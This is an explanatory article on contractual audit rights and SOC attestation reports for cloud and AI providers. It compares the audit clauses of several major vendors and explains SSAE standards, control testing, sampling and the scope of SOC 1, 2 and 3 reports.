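# Third-party attestation and customer audit rights for cloud and AI service providers

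## Outsourced services and the customer's right to audit

Companies that once ran their own computers now rent much of what they need from outside firms: storage, payroll software and, in the last few years, AI models that answer questions or draft text. The buyer of such a service can rarely walk into the seller's data center and look around. Two instruments make up for part of what it misses. One is an audit right, a power under contract or statute to examine the provider's records, systems or premises, which the customer exercises itself or through an agent. The other is an attestation report: an independent accountant examines the provider's safeguards and gives an opinion on them that many customers can read. Customers more often get the report. (In the accounting standards behind these reports, the provider is a "service organization" and the customer a "user entity".)

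### What a bank cannot see

A bank with a few thousand employees might run its payroll on a provider's cloud and use an assistant built on the same provider's language model to answer customers' questions about cards and fees on its website. Salaries, tax numbers and transcripts of customers' conversations are then all stored on machines the bank does not own. The bank can see its settings, its invoices and whatever logs the provider makes available. It cannot see which of the provider's engineers can open the payroll database, whether an engineer who resigned last month still has a working password, or how well the provider keeps the bank's data apart from other customers' data. Under Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, for instance, many customers share the same Google-owned servers, and software keeps their data apart.

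A bank's provider may itself rent infrastructure from another company. SIFMA's *Navigating Regulatory Challenges in Cloud Services Agreements* (2024), a paper from the trade association of US broker-dealers, investment banks and asset managers, describes "indirect" cloud providers, which are subcontractors with whom the bank has no contract. The same few infrastructure companies often supply many of a bank's vendors.

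A financial institution that uses cloud services remains responsible for managing the risk. According to SIFMA, it must still run a vendor management program, with due diligence on each vendor and monitoring for as long as the service lasts. SIFMA's paper quotes a 2020 statement by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, which coordinates US bank examiners, that failure to manage cloud risk effectively "may be an unsafe or unsound practice". Canada's banking supervisor likewise holds banks accountable for the risks of their third-party arrangements. SIFMA's members would like better terms from cloud companies, so the paper is not neutral, but it cites the regulators' own texts on this point.

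If the payroll file leaks, the employees and the supervisor will turn to the bank, whose claim against the provider may be much smaller than its loss. The *Commercial Terms of Service*, the standard contract of Claude's maker, Anthropic, exclude consequential losses. They also cap each side's remaining liability at the previous twelve months' fees, except for its duties to indemnify the other. If the bank paid $300,000 in that time and the leak cost it $5 million, it could recover at most $300,000 where the cap applies.

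The bank also signs a statement about the security of systems it has not examined. Google's customers agree that its measures provide "a level of security appropriate to the risk", and Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) and Microsoft's data protection addendum (2025) contain much the same acknowledgment. Microsoft's addendum also makes the customer "solely responsible" for deciding whether the measures meet its requirements, which the bank cannot do on any real basis without evidence.

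### Control, assurance, attestation, certification

The evidence concerns controls, which are policies or procedures meant to prevent, detect or correct a particular failure. Anthropic lists a preventive control that would apply to the engineer who resigned in March. Users with privileged access to customer data lose it promptly when their employment ends. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, promises in the addendum for its European Sovereign Cloud to review access privileges at least every quarter, which would catch a former employee whose access had not been removed. Both are written commitments, and a provider can fail to follow them.

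Assurance is confidence, based on evidence, in a claim, such as the claim that the provider follows its policy. An accountant who examines controls aims for reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. This work is an attestation, an engagement in which an independent accountant reports a conclusion on a subject measured against stated criteria. Most of the reports that cloud and AI companies give customers are labeled SOC, for System and Organization Controls.

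In certification, an accredited body issues a certificate confirming that an organization meets a standard, commonly ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. A SOC report instead gives an opinion that the customer has to read, and the opinion may be favorable overall even when the report records exceptions, instances in which a control did not operate as described. Google's addendum lists its ISO certificates and SOC reports under separate headings. OpenAI's *Security Measures* refer to the company's SOC 2 work as "certification audits", although a SOC 2 engagement produces an opinion rather than a certificate.

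An audit right gives a customer the power to choose an auditor and put its own questions to the provider. Certificates and attestation reports come from audits that the provider arranges. Microsoft and AWS, for example, have outside auditors examine them at least once a year, but they select and pay those auditors themselves. Contracts use the word "audit" for both arrangements, and sometimes for only a review of existing documents. A Google customer may "conduct an audit" by reviewing Google's certificates and SOC reports.

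### Four powers that go by one name

A contract can give a customer the right to ask for information, read a report, test a system or enter premises, and it can grant any of these rights without the others.

Asking for information is the cheapest way for a bank to check a provider. The bank sends a questionnaire or requests the security policy, and must rely entirely on what the provider tells it. OpenAI (2025), for example, agrees in its data processing addendum to provide its privacy and security policies, and other information needed to show compliance, no more than once a year and to the extent that data protection law requires it.

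An attestation report gives a bank an outside auditor's examination of the provider, but the tests may not cover what the bank cares about, and the bank may receive only a summary. OpenAI offers "summary details" of its SOC 2 audits on reasonable request. The software company Salesforce also shares OpenAI's *SOC 2 Report* through its own compliance site, but readers must first accept terms that bind them and their employers to confidentiality.

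Testing a service can involve trying to break into it or checking whether a sample of former employees' accounts still work. Providers generally arrange these tests themselves and share the results. Anthropic, for example, hires outside assessors each year to attack the systems that process customer data and gives customers a summary on request. UNCITRAL's *Notes on the Main Issues of Cloud Computing Contracts* (2019), a drafting guide from the secretariat of the United Nations commission on trade law, list "audit and security tests" together as something a contract may cover. The audit clauses of Google, AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention attack tests run by the customer. A bank that wants one has to negotiate it when the two sides agree on the audit's scope.

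The right to enter premises is the strongest audit power for some questions, such as whether the guards check badges and whether the backup generators exist. But a visit reveals next to nothing about the engineer's leftover password, which is an entry in an access system that may be administered from another continent. To check for it, the bank would do better to spend an hour viewing that system than a day in the server hall.

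### The parts of an audit clause

UNCITRAL advises parties to address the scope, frequency, formalities and costs of audits, to decide whether a professional firm must conduct them, and to consider special arrangements for audits after an incident. Parties negotiate mostly over the details of these terms.

Contracts differ on who may conduct the audit. The bank's own security staff know its concerns, while an outside firm brings method but costs more. Microsoft accepts only an "independent, accredited third-party audit firm". Google accepts the customer or an independent auditor, but it may object to an auditor it reasonably considers unqualified, insufficiently independent, a competitor or "otherwise manifestly unsuitable". The customer must then appoint another auditor or do the audit itself. Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, goes further by requiring both sides to agree on any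 outsider who will see the audit information. Its clause is among the samples in Law Insider's *Additional Business Terms for Reviews and Audits*, part of an online collection of contract language.

An audit's scope matters more than who conducts it. The five companies' audit clauses are all limited in scope because they sit in data protection addenda and serve to check the promises made there. OpenAI's clause, for example, covers audits "necessary to confirm" that it handles personal data as agreed. The bank could use such a clause to find out who had opened the payroll file, but could hardly use it to learn whether the payroll software computes overtime correctly or how often the assistant quotes customers the wrong fee. Anthropic's commercial terms leave the customer to evaluate the model's outputs. Microsoft will make available the systems, facilities and documents involved in processing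 the customer's data, but never other customers' data or unrelated systems. For one product, a set of connectors that scan data across several clouds, its audit commitments also exclude third parties' computers and data centers.

Clauses that limit how often a customer may audit typically allow one audit a year. That suits routine checks but is less suitable for a bank that audited in January and learns of a break-in in June. Anthropic therefore lifts its twelve-month limit when there are indications of non-compliance or when a regulator requires another audit. OpenAI's clause has no such exception. The terms on notice are vague. They require the parties to agree on a start date or the customer to give "reasonable" warning, and none of the companies specifies how many days may pass before a customer's audit must begin. Microsoft does promise that negotiations over scope, timing and fees will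 not allow it to "unreasonably delay" the audit.

Some audit clauses depend on an actual or suspected incident or breach. Under Upwork's, a customer subject to European data protection law may audit if a data incident has occurred in the previous six months or is reasonably suspected; otherwise, the customer must pay all of Upwork's costs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites Data Processing Addendum* is stricter, requiring both reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the addendum and a right of audit under a data protection law. Even then, the customer first receives a summary of audit reports. Such conditions are difficult for the bank to meet because the provider holds most of the facts that would justify suspicion.

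Cost can determine whether a customer ever uses its audit right. The customer normally pays its own auditor and often pays for the provider's staff time too. UNCITRAL mentions an alternative for audits that follow an incident, in which the party responsible for the incident reimburses some or all of the expense. Anthropic goes partway by not requiring the customer to cover Anthropic's costs if the audit responds to a security breach or is required by law.

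Providers also limit what the customer may do with its audit findings. Under OpenAI's addendum, the results are OpenAI's confidential information, even though the customer paid for the audit. Anthropic's addendum allows the customer to use them only to meet its regulatory audit requirements and confirm compliance with the addendum. Under either clause, a bank that discovered a serious weakness would have trouble warning the provider's other customers, who may be exposed to the same weakness.

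The audit clauses are least detailed on repair. Microsoft "shall promptly cure" any material non-compliance found in a customer's audit, once the customer has shared the report. The audit clauses of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic contain no equivalent duty. Their customers still have a remedy, because a provider that breaks its security promises is in breach of contract whether or not an auditor noticed. But those customers must argue that there was a breach, and the liability cap may limit what they can recover, whereas a cure clause would give them something specific to demand. Microsoft separately promises to fix whatever is raised in the audits it commissions itself, but "to the satisfaction of the auditor" rather than the customer.

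### When the vendor audits the customer

The first audit clause in a software contract may well let the vendor check that the customer uses no more than it has paid for. Vendors have long reserved this right. Microsoft's standard customer agreement lets Microsoft verify a customer's compliance "at any time upon 30 days' notice", at Microsoft's expense, by sending an independent auditor or asking the customer to audit itself. Microsoft's *GSA Commercial Supplier Agreement Terms*, written for sales to the US federal government, keep the 30 days' notice and add conditions such as working in normal business hours and following the customer's reasonable security rules.

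AI developers also check how customers use their services, though they are concerned less with unpaid licenses than with what people do with the model. Anthropic's customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information to verify their identity and their use of the service, and Anthropic may suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes that the customer is breaking the usage policy.

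Microsoft's right to audit the bank under the license clause is easier to use than the bank's right to audit Microsoft. Microsoft only has to give thirty days' notice, while the bank must first agree with Microsoft on scope, timing, duration, evidence and fees. Because both are audit clauses, a procurement officer might find the license clause and tick the box marked "audit rights", but that clause gives the bank no right to audit Microsoft.

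### If the report is not enough

The bank has read its provider's SOC 2 report and is unhappy with it, perhaps because the auditor found that some departing engineers kept their access for weeks, or because the report does not cover the assistant. It asked for more detail and received only a one-paragraph reply. What it can do next depends on whether it signed the provider's terms or its own.

| Provider | What opens the way to a customer audit | Who carries it out | How often | Who pays |
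|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A written request | Customer or its auditor | Once in 12 months, with exceptions | Customer, with relief after a breach or where law requires the audit |
| Microsoft | Reports cannot reasonably meet the customer's audit requirements under data protection law | Accredited outside firm | No stated limit | Customer, including Microsoft's time |
| Google | A privacy law requires it | Customer or its auditor, subject to objection | No stated limit | Customer; Google may add a fee |
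| OpenAI | A data protection law requires it | Customer or someone acting for it | Once a year | Customer |
| AWS | An instruction to AWS | Auditors whom AWS selects | AWS audits at least yearly | AWS |

Anthropic's clause is the easiest to invoke. The bank doesn't have to cite any law, and if it had already used its yearly audit, the exception in the SOC report might count as an indication of non-compliance. Getting a problem fixed after the audit is harder. Because there is no cure clause, the bank's main options are to terminate, which the commercial terms allow at any time with notice, or to allege a material breach and give Anthropic thirty days to fix it.

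Microsoft sets a stricter condition for an audit but offers a stronger remedy afterwards. The bank must show that reports and documentation cannot reasonably satisfy its audit requirements under data protection law, and general unease about the report would probably not be enough. If the bank's auditor then finds material non-compliance, Microsoft must fix it. These are the April 2025 terms, and Microsoft has since revised the addendum. PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026), a trade-press report, describes a May 2026 change that cut customers' notice of new AI subcontractors from six months to thirty days. Rights that depend on a vendor's published terms can change in this way from one contract to the next.

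The bank's right to audit Google depends on which privacy law covers the data. Where European data protection law applies, Google commits to allow audits, including inspections, and to provide all the information needed to demonstrate compliance. Where no applicable privacy law requires a customer audit, the bank has the certificates and the SOC reports. If those are not enough to meet its own legal duties on security, it can also request "additional reasonable cooperation and assistance", a phrase that does not specify how much help Google must give.

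OpenAI also limits the right to audits that are legally necessary, and it may supply a summary of its audit reports instead wherever the law permits. A bank that already finds the full report inadequate could therefore receive only a summary of it. Another provision in the addendum is firmer, but it covers only data under California's consumer privacy act. If the customer reasonably believes that OpenAI's processing of such data does not meet the act's requirements, and notifies OpenAI, the two sides must try to remedy the matter. If they cannot, OpenAI will stop processing the affected data on the customer's written instruction, which protects the data but means the customer can no longer use the service for it.

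The AWS clause is the oddest of the five because the customer exercises its right to audit "by instructing AWS to carry out the audit described in Section 10", which is the annual audit that AWS commissions anyway. The bank may ask to change the instruction, for instance to have its own auditor look at access by former engineers. If AWS declines, the bank may terminate the agreement, but otherwise it is in effect left with the report from AWS's annual audit. Law Insider's *Customer Audits* reproduces nearly identical text from other AWS data processing addenda, so the wording is not unique to the European Sovereign Cloud.

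A threat to leave is less serious from a bank than from a customer that can easily move, because the bank would have to rebuild its payroll and its assistant elsewhere, quite possibly with another of the few companies that sell infrastructure on this scale. But banks and cloud companies do negotiate over the published terms, and SIFMA's paper collects compromises they have reached. Some laws also require audit rights that the standard clause omits, and Microsoft and Google both state that their audit terms do not change certain European legal protections. A small firm without a legal department gets the standard text, and it accepts OpenAI's addendum by clicking "I agree" or by using the service.

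## What an accountant attests under SSAE 16 and its successors

In a SOC report, a certified public accountant (CPA) gives an opinion on whether the provider has described its system fairly and designed suitable controls for it. The fuller kind of report also covers whether those controls worked over a stated period. US accountants do this work under the Statements on Standards for Attestation Engagements (SSAEs) of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). SSAE 16 dates from 2010. It never covered SOC 2, and a later statement replaced it in 2017, but many people still use its name for all SOC reports.

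ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) illustrates the procedure. ANS, a British hosting company, has published the report on its website, although the pages are marked "Proprietary and Confidential". The auditor's opinion takes up four pages, and the list of controls, tests and results takes up about 125.

### Description and assertion

ISAE 3402, the international standard for this work, sets conditions that the accountant (the "service auditor") must check before accepting the job. The text reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022) requires the auditor to be competent to do the work, the criteria to be suitable, and the scope to be broad enough that customers and their auditors are not unlikely to find the report useful. The provider must agree to hand over all relevant information it knows of and to give the auditor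 unrestricted access to its staff. If the provider asks to change the scope partway through, the auditor must see a reasonable justification. Without that rule, a provider could drop a system from the report once tests on it began to go badly.

The provider then writes a description of its system. ANS Group's description covers its services, its security commitments to customers, the boundaries of the system and any incidents since the last review. The company rents cloud hosting from Microsoft Azure and treats it as a carve-out, which means Azure's controls are outside the report. The description gives only the types of controls that the company assumes Azure has. It also lists what customers must do, under "complementary user entity controls". For a bank, that could include telling the provider promptly when one of the bank's administrators leaves. The auditor did not examine Azure's controls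 or the customers' controls, and the opinion holds only if both worked.

The provider also identifies the risks and chooses the controls to address them. In a SOC 1 report, which covers controls over customers' financial reporting, the provider normally also writes the control objectives that the auditor judges the controls against. A SOC 2 report uses the AICPA's published Trust Services Criteria instead. The auditor can conclude that the chosen controls are inadequate, but does not design better ones.

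In management's assertion, which comes next, the general manager for security at ANS Group confirmed, "to the best of our knowledge and belief", that the description was accurate and that the controls were suitably designed and had operated effectively for the whole year. Under ISAE 3402 the provider must have a reasonable basis for such a statement, so it cannot just wait for the auditor's findings. If it later emerges that nobody had closed departing engineers' accounts since the spring, a named manager will have signed a false statement, which gives the bank a more definite complaint than a disappointing audit would.

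### Four ways to test a control

The auditor next plans tests based on where the description might be wrong and where controls might have failed. The four usual methods are inquiry, observation, inspection and re-performance, and they differ considerably in the strength of the evidence they provide. For example, the auditor might test a control that requires the provider's IT staff to disable a departing employee's accounts within one working day.

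In an inquiry, the auditor asks the IT manager how the team learns that someone is leaving and what it does then. This is quick and often shows where to look, but it gives the auditor only the manager's word. *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (AICPA staff, Journal of Accountancy, 2026) notes that inquiry alone is not enough even for a review, a lighter service that gives only limited assurance. A SOC report comes from an examination, which has to reach reasonable assurance, the same level as an audit of financial statements.

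In observation, the auditor watches a technician disable an account. This shows that the technician knows how and that the system allows it, but not that the technician does it when no auditor is present.

In an inspection, the auditor checks records, for example by comparing employees' leaving dates in the personnel system with the account closure times in the access system. Inspection is usually the most informative test for a control that leaves a written trail, because it covers months when nobody was observing the control.

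Re-performance means the auditor carries out the control again and compares the results. If the provider reviews all access rights every quarter, the auditor can match the list of active accounts against the staff list for the same date and see whether the provider's reviewer caught the same stale accounts. If the reviewer had approved the whole list without reading it, an auditor who only inspected the signature would find nothing wrong, but one who re-performed the review would find the stale accounts it missed.

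All of these methods depend on the provider's data being complete. If the personnel system lists employees but not contractors, the auditor's sample can't include contractors, and no amount of testing will find a contractor's forgotten password. An auditor therefore has to check that the list is complete before sampling from it.

### What a sample of 25 can miss

A large provider may have thousands of staff departures in a year, and the auditor will check only a sample of them, commonly 25 for a control that operates often. How much a sample with no exceptions proves can be calculated with simple probability.

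Suppose the control fails for 5% of departing employees. Each randomly chosen departure then has a 95% chance of looking fine, so the chance that the auditor finds nothing wrong in a sample of 25 is 0.95^25, or about 28%. With a sample of 60, the chance falls to 0.95^60, or about 5%.

| True failure rate | Chance that 25 show no failure | Chance that 60 show no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 55% |
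| 2% | 60% | 30% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% |

A customer can also use the test results to estimate an upper limit on the true failure rate. If 25 instances show no failure, the customer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 11%. After 60 instances with no failure, the limit is about 5%. One failure in 25 is an observed rate of 4%, but at the same level of confidence the customer cannot rule out a true rate of 17%.

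These figures assume a large number of instances. If a small provider has 40 departures in the year and mishandles two of them, a sample of 25 has about a 13% chance of missing both failures, instead of 28%. A quarterly review happens only four times a year, so the auditor can test every one.

Whether this should worry the bank depends on the control. A 5% failure rate in completing security training on time is a minor problem. But if a provider fails to remove privileged access at the same rate, and 2,000 employees with that access leave each year, 100 of them will still have working administrator accounts, and an attacker needs only one. Sampling is better at showing whether a control generally works than at finding the single lapse that leads to a breach. Customers often cannot do the calculation themselves, because auditors commonly give the sample size only for controls where they found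 an exception.

### Exceptions and opinions

When a test finds a failure, the auditor records it beside the control as an exception. The entry might note that 2 of 25 sampled former employees kept their accounts for nine and sixteen days after leaving. The AICPA's draft of SSAE 16 required auditors to report such deviations even when they concluded that the provider had achieved the related control objective. The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, objected that this would add "confusing and unnecessary detail". The detail does make reports harder to read, and a table of tests can run to 125 pages. But the auditor judges what matters to customers in general, and a bank with unusually sensitive data needs to see the exceptions to judge for itself.

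The auditor's opinion covers the controls as a whole, so it can be favorable even when individual controls failed. The standard wording is that controls operated effectively "in all material respects" to provide reasonable assurance that the provider met its commitments. Suppose the two accounts that were closed late belonged to people whose laptops and building passes the provider had collected on their last day, the accounts could not be used from outside the office, and the logs contain no attempts to use them. Other controls then did what the late one should have done, and the auditor can reasonably give an unqualified opinion (the AICPA's term is "unmodified") with both exceptions still listed in the table.

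ANS Group received such a report, with a clean opinion from its auditor for the full year to July 31, 2025. The last section contains management's response to testing exceptions, so the tests evidently found some. The auditor applied no procedures to that response. If a provider writes there that it has retrained the staff responsible, the customer has only the provider's word until the next year's tests. A procurement officer who reads only the opinion will miss the exceptions and won't learn that nobody independent has checked the fixes.

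An auditor who cannot give a clean opinion has three alternatives, whose names come from financial statement audits. Under *AS 3105*, a standard from the PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of US public companies, an auditor gives a qualified opinion when a material departure from the accounting rules, or a lack of evidence, does not warrant a more severe response. In a SOC report, a qualified opinion means the auditor found the controls effective except for a stated problem. If the two former engineers could have logged in from home, and no other control would have stopped or detected them, the auditor would probably qualify the opinion on that point.

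An adverse opinion means that the auditor found the failures both material and pervasive. Safari Books Online's *AU-C 705 Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* reproduces the definition of "pervasive" for financial statements. It covers effects that are not confined to specific items, that could represent a substantial proportion of the whole, or that are fundamental to a reader's understanding. If the same definition is applied to the provider's controls, late account closures alone would hardly qualify. The failures might be pervasive if engineers also shared one administrator password, nobody reviewed access, and changes to the payroll software went live without approval. The auditor would then conclude that the controls did not provide reasonable assurance.

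An auditor issues a disclaimer, which gives no opinion, when missing evidence could have revealed a problem that is both material and pervasive. A provider that had deleted most of the year's access logs might receive one. The AICPA's SOC 2 guide includes a model report for this situation, the *Illustrative Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination*. A disclaimer gives customers no assurance, though they can mistake it for something milder than an adverse opinion because it contains no finding of failure.

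A qualified report is not always worse for a particular customer than a clean one. A bank is unaffected by a qualification about backups for a product it does not use, but it has reason to ask the provider about an exception on privileged access to the payroll database, even if the report is clean.

### One date or a whole period

A Type 1 report covers the description and the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period, and includes the tests and their results. The Journal of Accountancy's *Replacing SAS 70* (2010), by an AICPA technical manager, explains that suitably designed controls can achieve the control objectives if they operate effectively, and that controls that operate effectively do achieve them.

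A Type 1 report dated June 30 would show the bank that the provider had a sensible procedure for closing accounts on that date, but not whether anyone had followed it when the engineer resigned in March. A young provider may have nothing better to offer, because its controls have not been running long enough to test. A customer would normally expect a Type 2 report from an established provider.

The period covered by a Type 2 report varies. ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2023) covered six months, from February to July, whereas the company's 2025 report covered twelve. ATPI's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), on a travel company, covered only three months, from December 1, 2024 to February 28, 2025. Three months is long enough to test a daily control, but a quarterly access review happens only once in that time, and an annual disaster-recovery exercise may not happen at all. The bank should therefore check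 the dates on the cover first and compare them with those of the previous report, because two six-month reports a year apart leave half the year untested.

Reports are also issued some time after the period they cover. The period in the 2025 report on ANS Group ended on July 31, and the auditor signed on October 13, ten and a half weeks later. A customer whose financial year ended on December 31 would have had no audit evidence for its last five months. Providers cover the gap with a gap letter, also known as a bridge letter, in which management states whether, to its knowledge, the controls have changed materially since the period ended. The auditor neither tests nor signs that statement. Like a provider's answers to a questionnaire, it is unaudited evidence, and it becomes less persuasive as the gap lengthens. In the report, the auditor warns against applying its conclusions to later periods,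 because conditions may change and compliance with the procedures "may deteriorate".

### From SAS 70 to SSAE 16

The practice began as a service to other auditors. When an insurer outsources its claims processing, the processor's figures end up in the insurer's accounts, and the insurer's auditor needs some assurance that they are right. From 1992, the AICPA's Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70) governed how a CPA should report on the processor's controls and how the insurer's auditor should use the report. Companies soon advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified". The Journal of Accountancy pointed out that no such certification existed, and that the reports were mainly a way for one auditor to give another detailed information.

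In 2010 the AICPA split SAS 70 in two. The rules for auditors of companies that use a service provider stayed in the auditing standards. The rules for CPAs reporting on the service provider itself became SSAE 16, an attestation standard, because examining a description of controls is not an audit of financial statements. SSAE 16 took effect for reports on periods ending on or after June 15, 2011.

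The main innovation of SSAE 16 was to require a written assertion from management, which SAS 70 had not. In a Type 2 report under SAS 70, the auditor tested the operation of controls over a period but gave an opinion on their description and design as of a single date. A provider could have redesigned a weak control shortly before that date and still received a favorable opinion on its design. SSAE 16 required all parts of the Type 2 opinion to cover the same period. Auditors could also no longer use satisfactory results from earlier years to justify less testing in the current one. And they had to identify any tests carried out by the provider's internal auditors, so that readers could see how much of the evidence came from the provider's own staff.

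The AICPA based SSAE 16 on ISAE 3402, a new standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board that took effect on the same date. Much of ISAE 3402 was based on the earlier American standard, SAS 70, and the AICPA's guide to it. A provider with customers in both the United States and Europe could therefore expect broadly the same procedure under either standard. Most auditors at the time did not expect SSAE 16 to change their practice much.

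### Why there was no "SSAE 16 SOC 2"

SSAE 16 covered SOC 1 reports and never SOC 2, although vendors and some of the guides written for their customers describe SOC 2 as an SSAE 16 report. The standard became section AT 801 of the AICPA's attestation standards. Safari Books Online's *AT 801 Reporting on Controls at a Service Organization* defines its scope as controls likely to be relevant to customers' internal control over financial reporting, which is the subject of SOC 1. ISAE 3402 has the same limit and refers auditors to ISAE 3000, a more general international standard, for other controls.

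The Journal of Accountancy explained that many CPAs had used SAS 70 to report on matters it did not cover, such as the privacy of customers' data. Demand for such reports was growing with cloud computing, so the AICPA set up a task force to write a separate guide on security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Engagements under that guide, which became SOC 2, were performed under AT 101, the general section on attestation. The PCAOB's *AT Section 101* preserves the text of that section, which allowed a CPA to examine almost any subject for which another party was responsible.

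If a bank's contract from the years when SSAE 16 was in force required its payroll provider to supply "an SSAE 16 report", the provider could fully comply by supplying a SOC 1 report on payroll calculations, and the bank would learn little about who could read the payroll file. Contracts should specify which SOC report is required, its type and the period it covers.

### SSAE 18 and later amendments

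SSAE 18, which the AICPA issued in 2016, took effect on May 1, 2017 and replaced SSAE 16 and most of the other attestation standards. The AICPA was concerned that its standards were too long and unclear, so it reorganized them into layers with new section numbers, and an auditor applies several sections at once. AT-C 105 applies to every attestation engagement. A section in the 200 series sets the level of service, such as AT-C 205 for examinations, which include SOC reports. A section in the 300 series may add rules for a particular subject. SSAE 18 covers both SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports, but only SOC 1 has its own subject section, AT-C 320. ANS Group's SOC 2 auditor therefore worked under AT-C 105 and AT-C 205 alone.

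SSAE 18 also requires providers to identify the controls they assume their subcontractors have in place, as ANS does with Azure, and to monitor those subcontractors. Schellman's *What SSAE No. 18 Means for the SOC 1 Reporting World*, a paper from an audit firm, suggests reconciling a subcontractor's output and holding periodic discussions with its staff, but a provider can do both without observing the subcontractor's controls in operation.

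SSAE 21, in effect since 2022, divided examinations into two kinds. In an assertion-based examination, which stayed in AT-C 205, the responsible party first measures the subject against the criteria and makes an assertion, as providers do for SOC reports. In a direct examination, under the new AT-C 206, the accountant measures the subject and needs no assertion. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026) states that AT-C 206 is not available for subjects with their own section in the 300 series. An accountant could not use it, for example, to issue a SOC 1 report for a provider whose management declined to sign an assertion.

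Other amendments have affected SOC reports less. SSAE 19 dealt with agreed-upon procedures, in which the accountant carries out specified checks and reports findings without an opinion. SSAE 22 dealt with reviews. SSAE 23 aligned the attestation standards with the AICPA's rules on how firms manage the quality of their work. According to Cohn's *AICPA approves revised attestation standards*, its biggest change was to distinguish outside accountants who join the engagement team from those whose work the auditor only refers to. Accounting Today gave December 15, 2025 as the proposed starting date.

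### The 2026 draft

The AICPA (2026) announced in February that its Auditing Standards Board had voted to seek comment on revising the general sections of the attestation standards. It published the main draft, the AICPA's *Exposure Draft, Proposed SSAE Sustainability Information* (2026), on February 26. The draft would revise AT-C 105, AT-C 205 and AT-C 210, the section on reviews, and add two sections on companies' sustainability information. A companion document, the AICPA's *Exposure Draft, Proposed SSAE Amendments to SSAEs 18–19, 21* (2026), would adjust other sections to match.

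AICPA staff gave the reasons in the Journal of Accountancy. Clients want accountants to attest to more and more subjects, including cybersecurity and digital assets. Where the attestation standards don't cover an issue, accountants draw on the standards for financial audits, but they do so inconsistently.

For SOC reports, the revision of AT-C 205 matters most. The draft would require a more robust assessment of risk, including the risk of fraud and of breaches of law that affect the subject of the report. When the report covers whether controls operated effectively, the auditor would assess the risk in relation to each control's objective. The draft would also bring the rules on evaluating evidence closer to those for financial audits. For example, an auditor inspecting records of departed engineers would have more reason to ask whether the personnel list was complete and whether someone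 had filled in the closing dates shortly before the audit.

The AICPA has not proposed any new requirement specific to AT-C 320. But AT-C 205 applies to SOC 1 as well as SOC 2, so making it stricter would affect both. The practical effect is harder to predict, but it should be greatest at firms that now do the least, since careful auditors already check the list and consider fraud.

The accounting firm RSM strongly supports the timetable in its completed copy of the AICPA's *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE Common Concepts, Examination Engagements* (2026). It wants the definition of fraud to state that it covers acts by management, those charged with governance, employees and third parties. Grant Thornton's *Comment* is more critical and objects to "unnecessary structural complexity" from the reorganization and the many new headings.

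The comment period closed on June 30, 2026. The AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026) lists 23 responses, including letters from the four largest accounting firms, the GAO and the national association of state accountancy boards. Nearly all the respondents are accountants, their associations or government auditors. The list includes no cloud providers and no banks or other customers that regularly read SOC reports.

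The board has not yet deliberated on the comments, and the AICPA expects to adopt a final text in 2027. The AICPA's *Audit & Assurance* news list, which runs to October 28, 2026, includes no adoption, only a separate proposal that day to update the Trust Services Criteria. If the board issues the final standard by June 30, 2027, the new rules would apply to engagements beginning on or after June 15, 2029. Firms could adopt them earlier if they adopted the revised AT-C 105 at the same time. Until a firm adopts the new rules, its auditors will keep examining providers' controls under the current AT-C 205.

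## How SOC 1, SOC 2 and SOC 3 differ in scope

Customers can tell from the number on a SOC report what kind of subject the accountant examined and who may rely on the result. An accountant working under AT-C 205 can examine different subjects, such as a payroll calculation and a password policy, in much the same way.

A bank and its financial auditor can use a SOC 1 report to check whether the provider's controls keep errors out of the bank's accounts. The bank's security and procurement staff can use a SOC 2 report to check whether the provider protects its systems and its customers' data as promised. A SOC 3 report has the same scope as a SOC 2 report, but it is a short document that anyone may read and omits the auditor's detailed tests and results.

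The numbers distinguish the reports and are not levels that a provider works up through, so a payroll company may well need both a SOC 1 and a SOC 2. In "SOC 2 Type 1", the 2 stands for the subject and the 1 means that the opinion is limited to a single date. AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* describes a wider suite of services, including some for organizations that are not service providers, but cloud customers mostly encounter these three reports.

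| | SOC 1 | SOC 2 | SOC 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controls that bear on customers' financial reporting | Controls over security and, if the provider chooses, four other areas | As for SOC 2 |
| Criteria | Control objectives that the provider normally writes | Trust Services Criteria, plus criteria for the description | Trust Services Criteria |
| Permitted readers | Customers and their auditors | Customers and other informed readers, such as prospective customers and regulators | Anyone |
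| Contents | Assertion, opinion and description; a Type 2 adds tests and results | As for SOC 1 | Assertion, opinion and a short summary of the system |
| Types | Type 1 or Type 2 | Type 1 or Type 2 | No type label; normally covers a period, like a Type 2 |

### A SOC 1 report on a contract tool

SOC 1 suits services such as payroll or insurance claims processing, whose output enters the customer's financial records. ContractPod Technologies' *Type 2 SOC 1* (2024) is a less obvious case, because the company sells software that in-house lawyers use to draft, store and track contracts. The software includes Leah, an AI tool built partly on OpenAI's technology, which reads contracts for key dates and obligations and enters them in the customer's records.

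The report covers the year to September 30, 2024, and groups the company's controls under twelve headings. Some concern the customer's records directly, such as the input, validation and processing of transactions. Others cover general IT, such as information security, backups and software changes. A SOC 1 auditor tests general IT controls because a correct calculation is of little use if an intruder can alter the result.

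A SOC 1 report on a bank's payroll system could include a test of whether departing engineers lost their access, but the auditor would be interested in how those engineers could affect the bank's financial statements. An engineer who read every salary but changed nothing would not introduce an error into those statements, so a weakness that only let people read the payroll file might not affect the SOC 1 opinion.

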